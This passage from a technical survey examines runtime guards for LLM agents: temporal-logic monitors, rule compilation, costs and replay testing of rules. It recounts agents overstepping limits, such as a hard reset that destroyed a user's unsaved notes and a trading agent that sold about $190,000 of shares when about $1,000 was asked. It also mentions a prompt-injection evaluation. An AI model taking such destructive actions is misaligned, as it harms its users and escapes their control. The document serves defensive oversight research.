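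The second figure may overstate how well the rules generalise. Rules should not work better on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, so the two groups of tasks probably differ in other ways, such as how easy the preferences are to check. On a second benchmark, which tests memory, agents still violated 97.0% of the constraints in unfamiliar tasks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to constraints that no compiled rule covered. Task success on ClawArena was about the same with and without TRACE, so false blocks probably did not stop many tasks, although this is only an indirect measure.

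Text patterns also limit what such rules can express. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that a pattern matched against a command cannot determine what a function returns when a key is missing. To check that, a program has to run the function on a suitable example.

### Compiling written instructions into code

An engineer can also write the lesson of an incident into the agent's instruction file and have a model compile the file into checks. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that compiles files such as `AGENTS.md`, where developers set out a project's rules for coding agents. Those rules need not come from an incident, but turning them into checks is the same problem.

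ContextCov first restores the context that a sentence loses when it stands alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A model then classifies the rule as being about commands, source code or project structure, and a coding agent writes a Python check for it. ContextCov tests that the code runs and stores it in a file that developers can read and edit. For rules about commands, it puts a small wrapper in front of each program concerned so that the check runs first.

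On 300 programming tasks in 12 Python projects, agents using ContextCov complied in 88.3% of runs, compared with 67.0% for agents that only had the instructions in their prompt and 50.3% for agents whose work a second model criticised. A run counted as compliant if ContextCov's own checks found no violation in the final code. The agents using ContextCov had up to five rounds to satisfy those same checks, while the others never saw them. The 88.3% therefore measures how well agents satisfy the checks, which is not exactly how well they follow the instructions. When people reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code, they agreed with 82.8%.

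The number of programming tasks solved, which is measured independently of the checks, is more reassuring. Agents solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% without it, so the incorrect reports did not do much harm overall. Results varied by project, and on pylint the number of solved tasks fell from three of six to none. The average task took 422 seconds with ContextCov and 328 without it.

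When an instruction is ambiguous, ContextCov chooses the strict reading. For example, given the instruction "Use pnpm", a tool for installing JavaScript packages, it blocks three competing tools everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false block by making the instruction more precise, while a violation that nobody notices stays in the code. That argument is weaker when the agent works overnight and nobody is there to correct a false block.

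Sharma is more lenient with rules that only a model can judge, such as a ban on using another component's stored settings. ContextCov warns about violations of these rules but does not block them, whereas AIR blocks on a model's judgment. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on which approach is better. It tests a gate that records which steps of a project are done, blocked or cancelled, and refuses any action that contradicts the record. On generated projects, where the record settles whether an action is allowed, a large Qwen3 model completed 38% of projects without error with only the conversation and 98% with the gate. The advantage shrank when the model reasoned before each turn. On another benchmark, the right action depended on recognising a cue in free text, and a model had to make that judgment for the gate.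 There, a smaller agent did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone, and showing agents the record worked at least as well as the gate.

For the lost notes, this is a reason to split the rule in two. A script can check for uncommitted changes and block the reset if it finds any. Judging whether the user still wants those changes requires interpreting free text, and a model that does this should ask the user instead of deciding alone.

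## Compiling a rule into a guard, and what it costs to run

A guard has to check its rules before every call. For a rule about the past, it can store a few bits instead of the whole trace. If it stored the trace and evaluated each formula from the beginning every time, the work for each check would grow with the length of the run.

### One bit for the unsaved-edits rule

The rule G(reset → ¬(¬save S edit)) forbids a reset if there has been an edit and no save since. Let dirty(t) be true when the inner part, ¬save S edit, holds at event t. This can happen in two ways. Either event t is an edit, or the inner part already held at the previous event and event t is not a save:

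dirty(t) = edit(t) or (dirty(t−1) and not save(t))

Before the first event, dirty is false. The guard therefore needs only the last value of dirty and the labels of the proposed call. It blocks the call if the call is a reset and dirty(t) is true.

| t | Event | dirty(t−1) | dirty(t) | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | false | true | allows |
| 2 | read | true | true | allows |
| 3 | save | true | false | allows |
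| 4 | edit | false | true | allows |
| 5 | reset | true | true | blocks |

The guard does the same small amount of work at event 5,000 as at event 5. The rule for the Replit case, which forbids a push during a code freeze, has the same form and also needs one bit.

The equation leaves out some details that a working guard must handle, such as failed commits. The guard should set dirty to false only after the result shows that the commit succeeded. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a guard called ContrAgent that checks each call before execution, adds the result to the call's record when it arrives, and removes rejected calls from the monitored trace.

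One shell command can also contain several events. The command `git commit -am notes; git reset --hard` gets both the *save* and *reset* labels, so the equation sets dirty to false and the guard allows it. But the semicolon makes the reset run even if the commit fails. A stricter guard would reject the combined command and require the agent to send the two parts separately.

If a user overrides the guard and the reset runs, the edits are gone but dirty stays true. The guard would then block the next reset even though there are no edits to protect. The program should therefore also set dirty to false after a reset runs.

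### Larger formulas

The same method works for any formula that looks only at the past. "Since" and "once" each need one stored bit:

(p S q)(t) = q(t) or (p(t) and (p S q)(t−1))

(once p)(t) = p(t) or (once p)(t−1)

The operator "previously" also needs one bit, which holds the last value of its operand. A formula with m of these operators therefore needs m bits, however long the run is. The program computes the innermost parts of the formula first and works outwards. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published a construction of this kind in 2002.

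For formulas about future events, the standard method is to build a deterministic finite automaton, in which each event leads from one state to exactly one next state. Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, but for a formula of size n it can have up to roughly 2^(2ⁿ) states. The automaton has to track which parts of the formula the rest of the run must still satisfy, and n parts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. "Or" and "eventually" can leave several combinations open at once, so each state records a set of combinations. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. By comparison, a monitor for a past formula with m bits stores only their current setting, out of at most 2ᵐ.

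These are worst cases. The automaton for the unsaved-edits rule has just three states: clean, dirty and violated.

ContrAgent avoids building the automaton in advance. It stores a residual formula, which describes what the rest of the run must satisfy, and rewrites it after each event. Take the forward-looking version of the unsaved-edits rule, G(edit → ¬(¬save U reset)), and call it R. The residual then changes as follows:

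- After an edit, it is R ∧ ¬(¬save U reset), which adds "no reset before a save" to the original rule.
- A file read leaves it unchanged.
- A save turns it back into R.
- A reset before the save turns it into "false", so ContrAgent blocks that call.

The time per event depends on the formula and on the work of labelling the event, but not on the length of the trace.

### Rules that compare data

A single bit is not enough to prevent duplicate orders. Suppose a purchasing agent has placed the same order twice, and an engineer writes the rule "never order the same product from the same supplier again". A monitor with only the proposition *order* would block every order after the first. The rule compares data, so it needs a separate bit for each pair of product p and supplier s:

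ordered(p, s, t) = order(p, s, t) or ordered(p, s, t−1)

The guard blocks a new order for a product and supplier if that pair's bit was already true. It can create the bit when the pair first appears, so it has to store only the pairs that have occurred. A company with 500 products and 20 suppliers has 10,000 possible pairs, which take up about a megabyte at 100 bytes each. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as the rule compares more values. If the rule also compares the delivery date, 365 possible dates raise it to 3.65 million.

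Whether the guard can free this memory depends on the rule. With the per-file version of the unsaved-edits rule, the guard can delete a file's entry as soon as the agent saves the file. With the duplicate-order rule, it can never delete an entry, because a repeat may come at any time. The duplicate-order rule would also block a legitimate repeat order a month later. Limiting the rule to orders placed within 24 hours of each other solves both problems. The guard also has to keep the entries between runs, because an agent that crashes after placing an order may place it again when it restarts.

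The program must also recognise when two values are the same. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that follow company procedures, such as rules for booking travel. The guard ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces when it compares values, so it would match "ACME" with "Acme" but not with "Acme Ltd". One of its rules requires a separate distance check for each route before booking, so checking Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

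*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) puts such comparisons into the rule language. Its rules can begin with "for every x in D", where D is a list of values that a program extracts from the trace, such as all the files the agent has read. The program substitutes each value for x and checks the resulting formulas one by one. The paper's algorithm evaluates them on the whole trace up to the proposed call, so the work grows as the run gets longer.

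AgentLTL uses the same rules to block calls and to score completed runs. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

In their tests, Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules from one correct run of each task. The rules specified the order and number of tool calls and their exact arguments. This was reasonable because every task prescribed a fixed procedure. For most real work, rules this strict would penalise other correct ways of doing the task.

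### What a guard can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor limited to watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the events so far. If a property has no bad prefixes, a run that is going to violate it could still comply at every point. Halting might therefore cut off a run that would have complied, while waiting lets the violation happen.

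Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later described edit automata, which can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. For the lost notes, a guard could insert a save before the reset. This turns "edit, reset" into "edit, save, reset", which complies with the rule and lets the agent continue. The save could be `git stash`, but that command fails when a conflict has left files unmerged, as can happen during a rebase. The guard would then have to block the reset. Copying the changed files to another folder before the reset would avoid this problem.

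In theory, edit automata can also enforce some properties that are not safety properties. They do this by holding back a series of actions until it is complete, then releasing it all at once. This is hard with an agent, because the agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, and a guard has no real result to return for a call it is holding back.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer engineers several responses in a small rule language. Each AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. A rule for the lost notes could look like this:

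```
rule @protect_unsaved_edits
trigger Shell
check
    is_hard_reset
    has_unsaved_edits
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The response `user_inspection` pauses the agent and lets the user decide whether the edits still matter. The other responses stop the run, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider its plan. AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so an engineer would have to program the dirty bit inside `has_unsaved_edits`. This is possible because AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions that can read the run so far.

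Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky cases in a set of coding tasks. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. As with AIR's model-written rules, some were too narrow and recognised only the files and folders named in the examples. A rule for a household robot was so broad that it banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

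### Duties and interrupted work

A guard that only blocks cannot make an agent save its edits. But if the agent has to make a call named `done` to finish, the guard can block that call until the agent has saved. The rule becomes

G(done → ¬(¬save S edit))

or "never finish while an edit is unsaved". This is a safety property, and the guard can check it with the same dirty bit.

MENTOR blocks `done` in this way while any duty remains open, but lifts the block after a set number of calls so that the agent doesn't get stuck. In tests on the MANTRA benchmark, the limit was 25 calls out of a maximum of 40. ContrAgent instead checks for open duties when the session ends, prompts the agent to complete them and records a failure if it does not. When the agent must fulfil a duty in its next action, ContrAgent rejects every other call until the agent makes the required one. None of these methods works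 if the agent's process crashes.

Stopping an agent can itself do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a transaction partway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, a shop's agent might be stopped after refunding a customer but before cancelling the delivery. The lost-notes incident began when the agent found an unfinished rebase. A guard for multi-step work therefore needs a rule for what happens after a block, such as undoing the earlier steps or calling a person.

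Their experiment gives some evidence on how strict that response should be. They tested seven models on tasks with simple arithmetic tools and compared two guards with no guard. The milder guard blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. The stricter guard ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Five models had higher compliance scores with the milder guard than with no guard. The other two, which had the highest scores with no guard, scored slightly lower with the milder one. Three models scored lower with the stricter guard than with no guard. Kimi-K2.6, for example, scored 0.831 with no guard, 0.891 with the milder guard and 0.724 with the stricter one.

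This is partly because a run that ends early misses required steps, which lowers its score. The arithmetic tools also had no lasting effects, so the experiment did not measure the damage from half-finished work. The milder guard would be a poor choice for a hard reset, because an agent could destroy the notes by sending the same command twice.

### Dead ends

A call can obey every rule when it is made and still leave the agent unable to finish without breaking one. Suppose an agent must archive a report before it finishes, and it may not archive anything after locking the folder. If it locks the folder first, it hasn't broken either rule yet, but it is no longer allowed to archive the report.

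A guard that checks only for immediate violations would allow the lock, and ContrAgent might too. Xiao and colleagues note that ContrAgent reports a violation when the residual formula simplifies to "false", which can happen later than the first bad prefix. Here the residual would contain both "eventually archive" and "never archive", and a simple rewriting program may not detect the conflict. Dantas and colleagues found a broader version of this limitation in their survey of 38 studies. They describe runtime monitoring as the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

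Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks whether any continuation of the run would satisfy the rules. It translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into logical formulas, then uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. No continuation after the lock would satisfy the rules, so Agent-C would reject the lock. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so it blocks the call if Z3 runs out of time, even if the call is legitimate.

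Agent-C's rules can also look up the current state of a tool. For a refund, a rule can check the shop's records for whether the payment method matches the original. For a reset, a similar lookup could check Git for uncommitted changes. However, Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tool's state. If a person saves a file between the lookup and the reset, the reset can still destroy the change.

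The solver's answer can be too optimistic, because the continuation it finds may depend on results the agent doesn't control. A purchase may require two steps, for instance, and a manager may refuse the approval that the second one needs. MENTOR therefore treats the run as a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and its environment, which chooses their results. Before the guard is in use, a program works through the possible moves and marks the unsafe and progressing calls at each point. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and progressing if it helps to fulfil an open duty.

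Combined rules can also leave an agent with no permitted call. After two incidents, an engineer might require a save immediately after every edit and forbid any save until the tests have run on the latest edit. After one edit, saving breaks the second rule and any other call breaks the first. ContrAgent checks in advance whether all its rules can hold together and lists the smallest groups that conflict. But this check would not report these two rules if they are written as plain conditions on the whole run, because a run without any edits satisfies both.

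### Suggesting the next call

An agent that receives only a refusal may try the same call again. Anand and colleagues observed this often when they compared MENTOR with other guards. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether agents follow written policies, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation for them. In another task, a user asked for a business-class flight that company policy prohibited. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but the agent, given no advice about what to do instead, booked nothing in five runs.

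MENTOR suggests a call that would be allowed, using a solver to find suitable arguments. For the business-class request, it suggests the same booking in economy class. If the agent has skipped a required step, MENTOR names that step and quotes the relevant part of the manual. After a permitted call, it also reminds the agent of any duties it still has to fulfill.

If a model exposes its next-token probabilities, MENTOR can also act before the agent has written the call. It sets the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe tools to zero and raises the probability of tokens that lead to tools that advance the task. This helped the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which sometimes failed to act on written advice. The share of tasks it completed correctly in all five attempts rose from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% across four sets of tasks.

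An agent running on Gemma 4 passed all five attempts on 16% of retail tasks without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR's written advice. Anand and colleagues used MENTOR's own process to write the AgentSpec rules, so the difference probably comes more from enforcement and advice than from who wrote the rules. MENTOR's rules come from written manuals, but the same kind of advice could accompany a rule learned from an incident. In the lost-notes incident, the guard would block the reset and suggest a commit or stash first.

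### Measured costs

The table compares simple programmed checks, a solver and judgments by a language model. The added time per task is how much longer the same agent takes with a guard than without one.

| Type of check | System and test | Time without guard | Added time | Model and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed conditions | AgentSpec, coding tasks | 25.4 s per run | 2.83 ms per check | not named |
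| Programmed conditions | AgentSpec, household tasks | 9.82 s per run | 1.11 ms per check | not named |
| Temporal rules | ContrAgent, recorded runs | – | 0.16 ms per call | GPT-4o; Apple M4 Pro laptop |
| Temporal rules | ContrAgent, customer service | 1.96 s per task | 0.135 s per task | Gemini 2.5 Flash; Apple M4 Pro laptop |
| Model judge | Second language model, same customer-service tasks | 1.96 s per task | 1.34 s per task | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent; same laptop |
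| Programmed conditions | AgentSpec, retail and airline tasks | 333 s per task | 76 s per task | Qwen3-32B; 4 Nvidia H100s and an Intel Xeon 8452Y |
| Solver | Agent-C, same retail and airline tasks | 333 s per task | 147 s per task | same |
| Model judge | DynaGuard-8B, same retail and airline tasks | 333 s per task | 161 s per task | same |

A programmed check takes almost no time compared with an agent's run. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one AgentSpec check takes about 0.01% of the average run. Loading a rule adds a one-time delay of 1.42 milliseconds. The guard's response can take much longer than the check, especially if it has to wait for a user or a model.

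The times per task are harder to interpret because they include everything that happens after a block. AgentSpec added 76 seconds per task in the Agent-C study. At 2.83 milliseconds per check, that is enough time for about 27,000 checks, far more than an agent makes in one task. Most of the extra time probably came from longer conversations, since a blocked agent has to generate another call. Longer conversations probably also account for much of Agent-C's 147 seconds, so this figure does not measure the solver's speed.

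Blocking can also shorten a run. On tasks where a user tried to get the agent to break a rule, runs averaged 27.8 seconds without a guard and 25.2 seconds with AgentSpec. They averaged 44.1 seconds with DynaGuard's model judge and 49.9 seconds with Agent-C's solver, so a solver is not always faster.

Agent-C's main advantage over DynaGuard was reliability at a similar overhead. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, every Agent-C run complied with the policy, as expected from its theorem, compared with 77.1% of DynaGuard runs. DynaGuard also needed 81.4 GB of graphics memory on these tasks, while Agent-C needed 69.7 GB and the unguarded agent 67.7 GB.

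How a guard replaces a rejected call also affects its overhead. With open models, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and generate from there. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. In a test with Qwen3-8B, returning to the start of the call reduced generated tokens by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks.

ContrAgent had a larger speed advantage over a model judge. It added about 7% to the time of a typical customer-service task, while the judge added 68%. Putting the written procedure in the agent's prompt added 46%, because the model had more text to process. AIR, which leaves its checks to the agent's own model, made tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

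A programmed check still depends on correct labels, which can require a model to produce. MENTOR uses one to turn users' requests and free-text results into labelled events. Anand and colleagues describe the delay from their guard as negligible on a cluster with Intel Xeon Gold 5317 processors and Nvidia A100 graphics cards. Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per test case. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 10,000 similar tasks a day would pay $30 to $120 daily. After training on GPT-4.1's labels, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed as well as a commercial labeller cheaper than GPT-4.1, and a company can run Qwen3-4B without paying a fee per task.

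## Replaying recorded runs to detect rules that fit too closely or too loosely

A guard can run quickly and enforce its formula perfectly even when the formula is wrong. Before putting a guard in front of a working agent, an engineer can replay stored traces to see which calls the guard would have blocked. Replay can reveal that a rule fits too closely, meaning that it depends on incidental details of the incident, such as a folder name, and so misses other runs that fail for the same reason. It can also reveal that a rule fits too loosely because it covers successful behaviour as well.

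Detecting the two errors takes different evidence. Suppose a log holds ten runs in which a hard reset destroyed unsaved edits, and ten successful runs with a total of 40 calls that changed something:

| Rule | Failed runs with a block | Useful calls blocked in successful runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hard reset in the repository from the incident | 1 of 10 | 1 of 40 | fits too closely |
| No hard reset anywhere | 10 of 10 | 8 of 40 | fits too loosely |
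| No hard reset while an edit is unsaved | 9 of 10 | 1 of 40 | reasonable |

The last rule still makes two mistakes. It misses a run in which a person made the edits outside the agent's tools, and it blocks a reset that the user wanted.

### From failed runs to a compiled rule

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replays recorded runs as part of writing a rule. Its most detailed tests use ScienceWorld (the simulated science tasks from the OntoGuard study) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one kind of ScienceWorld task, the agent must "focus" on a thermometer before it focuses on the object it is testing. The wrong order can end the run at once.

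For each type of task, a language model reads failed and successful runs and fills in one or more of six templates:

| Template | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ordered_once` | Blocks an action until another action has happened once |
| `no_op_repeat` | Blocks an immediate repeat when nothing has changed |
| `idempotence_block` | Blocks an option that has already taken effect, including switching back and forth between two options |
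| `revisit_block` | Blocks a return to a place the agent has visited since a chosen action |
| `generic_deref` | Replaces a vague term such as "the substance" with the item the goal implies |
| `relevance_filter` | Limits a class of actions to items found in the goal text |

The model also chooses from a fixed list of extractors, which are small programs that read values from the goal text. It then writes the message the agent sees when the rule blocks something. A fixed compiler turns these choices into a guard. The compiler rejects a template paired with the wrong kind of extractor and fills in missing values with defaults. The thermometer rule uses `ordered_once`.

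The six templates limit which rules the model can express, and none of them captures the unsaved-edits rule. The closest, `ordered_once`, gives only the weaker rule "no reset without some earlier save", which does not protect edits made after that save.

### The acceptance test

The compiled guard g must then pass a replay over F, the stored failed runs for that type of task, and S, the successful ones. The test uses three numbers:

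cov(g) = (runs in F where g blocks at least one action) / (all runs in F)

eff(g) = (effective actions that g blocks) / (all effective actions)

ok(g) = the block rate on the runs in S alone

An effective action is one that changes what the agent observes. The second formula counts effective actions in the successful runs and in failed runs that earned a minimum partial score. It leaves out actions that changed nothing, because a rule against pointless repetition is supposed to block those. MetaAct accepts the guard only if

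cov(g) ≥ 0.3 and eff(g) ≤ 0.15 and ok(g) ≤ 0.10

In the example above, the rule for one repository fails because its coverage is 0.1. The ban on all hard resets fails because it blocks 8 of 40 effective actions, a rate of 0.20. The unsaved-edits rule passes.

When a guard fails the test, the model receives concrete counterexamples, including useful actions that the guard blocked and wasted steps that it missed. It can then propose another rule, for up to three rounds in total. In each round, MetaAct compares the best earlier set of rules, the new set and the two combined, and keeps the one with the highest value of

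J = ½ρ + ½cov − 2eff − 2ok

where ρ is the share of wasted steps that the guard catches. One extra percentage point on either block rate costs four times as much as an extra point of coverage earns. The search stops early if a guard passes the test and ρ is at least 0.8.

Replay needs no further model calls, because a deterministic guard always returns the same verdict on a stored action. To test advice in a prompt, engineers have to run the model again and see whether it follows the advice.

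The thresholds suit simulated tasks and would be lenient for many real ones. The share of blocked actions can also be low even when a rule is seriously disruptive. A rule that blocks one necessary call in every twelve-call run stops only about 8% of actions but interrupts every run, so an engineer should count interrupted runs as well as blocked actions.

### How well replay detects rules that are too broad

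Successful runs matter even while the model is writing the rule. In an early WebShop experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave the model only failures, and the resulting rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs. An engineer who gives a model only the incident log also risks getting a rule that blocks successful runs.

The acceptance test also predicted how rules would behave on new traces. On held-out ScienceWorld runs, accepted rules blocked harmfully in 6.5% of cases, compared with 23.1% for rejected rules. For catastrophic blocking, the paper's most severe category, the rates were 0.2% and 10.0%. The best single predictor was eff(g), which ranked a harmful rule as riskier than a harmless one about 97% of the time.

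Some harmful rules still pass. In a separate comparison of acceptance criteria, 18.8% of accepted rules were harmful with the full test, compared with 31.6% without the limit on eff(g). Removing the limit on ok(g) made no difference, because ScienceWorld supplied few successful runs to replay. Many teams have plenty of successful runs and few failures, so they may find the limit on ok(g) more useful.

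Wrong labels mostly made the test reject more rules. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels, the acceptance rate fell from 64.3% to 41.1%, while the share of accepted rules that were harmful rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%.

A block rate over all actions can miss a rule that disables one rarely used tool. If that tool accounts for 5% of effective actions, a rule that blocks every call to it can still pass MetaAct's test. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids this by counting separately for each pair of rule and tool. Its rules come from written policies rather than incidents, but it also replays them over the runs of an unguarded agent. In successful runs, one rule refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool, while the same condition refused no calls to another. Deleting the whole rule would have removed useful protection along with the mistake.

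NOMOS flags a pair only when the pair refuses at least 90% of such calls, so it detects only extreme errors. One pair passed with a refusal rate of 83.3%, although the tool had just six calls. Yu and colleagues also check rules against the tools' descriptions before replay, which can reveal problems without any stored runs. For example, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication.

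### Why rules that are too narrow are harder to detect

MetaAct's coverage requirement is much weaker than it looks. The ScienceWorld rules in one analysis were based on a median of two failed runs. With one, two or three failed runs, a guard that fires on just one of them has coverage above 0.3, so the test only checks whether the guard fires at all. The test also uses failures the model has already seen, so a rule tied to a folder name could easily pass.

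Across five repetitions of the process, which produced 112 rules, 71% of the rejected rules blocked nothing in the failed runs they were written for. Seven of ten rejected rules described an agent leaving the relevant place, which the original five templates could not express, so the researchers added a template called `revisit_block` and repeated the process. The number of task types with an accepted rule did not rise. They conclude that the main difficulty is turning a diagnosis in ordinary language into a rule that matches the recorded actions.

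Other systems explicitly require a rule to fire before they accept it. *FIRE* (2026) admits a policy derived from failures only if the policy fired in a focused test, produced a good result there, and passed a check of when it applies. In the castling experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, a similar requirement excluded the invented guard.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) measures how little can be learned about a guard from a single recording. Its system records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. To test a fix, the system replays the recorded output for the early steps, then runs the new tool code and the steps after it. In one of the paper's six incidents, a user asked a trading agent for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. In all six incidents, the test failed on the unguarded code and passed once the tool had a guard.

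They then made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests detected 51. Of the 141 changes they missed, 110 were undetectable by any test built from the same recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or produced the same decision with and without the change. None of the undetected changes let the original harmful action through. Replaying the $190,000 trade can therefore confirm that a limit stops that trade, but it can't determine whether the limit should be $2,000 or $100,000.

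The incidents in this study were short simulations without a real language model. The result about single recordings should still apply to agents that use one, because it follows from each recording containing only one input.

### How strict the test should be

A test with few successful runs will miss many overly broad rules. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays each candidate on at most three similar failures and two successes, and rejects it if any of these cases gets clearly worse. But a rule that wrongly blocks 20% of successful runs has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of blocking neither of two randomly chosen successes.

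A monitor set to give no false alarms can miss most failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learned alarm thresholds for stored runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. That may be acceptable if an alarm automatically resets the agent, but it would be poor protection against an irreversible deletion.

A replay test can also reject useful changes. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that learns decision rules from experts' work on shipping documents. Its developers tried rejecting any rule edit that lowered performance on a fixed set of cases by more than two percentage points. Accuracy in choosing actions stayed the same, but accuracy in choosing categories fell by about five percentage points, so they turned the test off. Having no check is also risky, because one of the developers' redesigns, which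 they had not measured in this way, lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points.

### The same rule as text and as a guard

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also tested whether compiling a rule is worth the effort. They compared groups of agents with the same model, tasks, action budget and evidence from failures. One group received the lesson as text in the prompt; for another, a guard enforced it.

| Runs with at least one violation | No added rule | Rule in the prompt | Compiled rule |
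|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The count of zero violations is weaker evidence than the task scores, because the same guard both blocked actions and counted violations. On ScienceWorld, the compiled rule raised the average score by 10.15 points out of 100, while the text lowered it by 0.15. On WebShop, the compiled rule added 8.01 points, and neither version of the text had a clear effect.

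The agents often failed to follow a rule even when shown it right after breaking it. After a block, the agent got a message stating the exact rule and two more attempts. It corrected itself in 88.1% of cases on WebShop but only 35.1% on ScienceWorld. Still, in a test with GPT-4.1-mini on ScienceWorld, showing the message without blocking raised the score by 5.65 points, and combining the two raised it by 8.63.

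Prompt text works better in some other settings. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The project-management experiment by Zhang, Kweon and Han suggests that the form of the text matters. Without step-by-step reasoning, the large Qwen3 model's success rate rose from 38% to 55% with an accurate checklist and to 84% with a direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done". Enforcement reached 98% in the same condition. When the model reasoned first, on larger projects, the instruction and enforcement performed about equally well, at 95% and 93%. The 70% figure for ScienceWorld therefore applies to a general lesson in a prompt, and a specific instruction at the right moment may do much better.

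MetaAct's results also vary. In its ablation study, which removed parts of the system one at a time, even the complete system had a violation rate of 16.7%. It produced accepted rules for only 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types. Compared with handwritten rules, it scored 6.8 points higher in one set of runs and 1.4 and 3.4 points lower in two others. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is −12.8 to +14.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned rules are as good as handwritten ones. All of these environments are simulations, so wrongly blocking an action lowers a score but doesn't affect a real customer.

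Rules that each pass replay can also block too many actions when combined. As the researchers combined more accepted rules, the share of actions blocked rose from 34.7% to 44.6%, and to 51.2% when the rules covered overlapping situations. With overlapping rules, the guard blocked more than half of all actions in 36.7% of runs. An engineer who adds a rule should therefore replay the whole set again.

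### What a stored trace cannot show

When a guard refuses a call, the agent reads the refusal and chooses another action, but the stored trace shows only what happened after the call went through. Replay is therefore reliable only up to the first block in a run, because later blocks in the same trace may be of calls the agent would never have made. In the lost-notes incident, replay can show that the guard stops the reset, but not whether the agent would then save the edits, ask the user or delete the folder with another command.

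Recording more unguarded traces does not remove this limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that two agents can behave identically without a guard but differently after a guard blocks them, with one stopping safely and the other attempting a new violation. No method that uses only unguarded traces can tell these agents apart.

The paper also gives evidence that blocking changes what happens next. It compares 389 pairs of guarded and unguarded runs in which an attacker hid instructions in data the agent would read. With a strict guard, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unguarded run and 5 succeeded only in the guarded one. With a milder guard, the figures were 29 and 22. Replaying the unguarded runs would have revealed the attacks each guard could stop, but not those that succeeded only with the guard in place.

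Replay can give exact results when the guard only ends the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) uses 336 stored runs to compare two rules for deciding when an agent should stop. Each decision depends only on the run so far, so cutting the trace at the first stop gives the exact result without another model call. A rule based on the agent's own progress reports ended 114 runs correctly, while one based on the state of the environment ended 164 correctly.

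*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out what a log of past runs can establish about a guard. If the guard would have blocked nothing in a run, the outcome would be the same as the recorded one. If it would have ended the run, the engineer needs to know whether the harm came before or after that point. In one test, a log that included this timing showed that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs. Without the timing, the lowest limit the log could establish was 15.9%.

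If the agent may continue after a refusal, the log gives only a range. The harm rate with the guard is

q = q₀ + m · p

where q₀ is the share of runs that the log already shows to be harmful under the guard, m is the share whose outcome is unknown, and p is the fraction of those unknown runs that would end in harm. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, q lies between q₀ and q₀ + m.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues applied this to two guards for an agent that ran shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. They had 7,200 stored runs and would approve a guard only if they could show that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%.

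| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a block | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate according to the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

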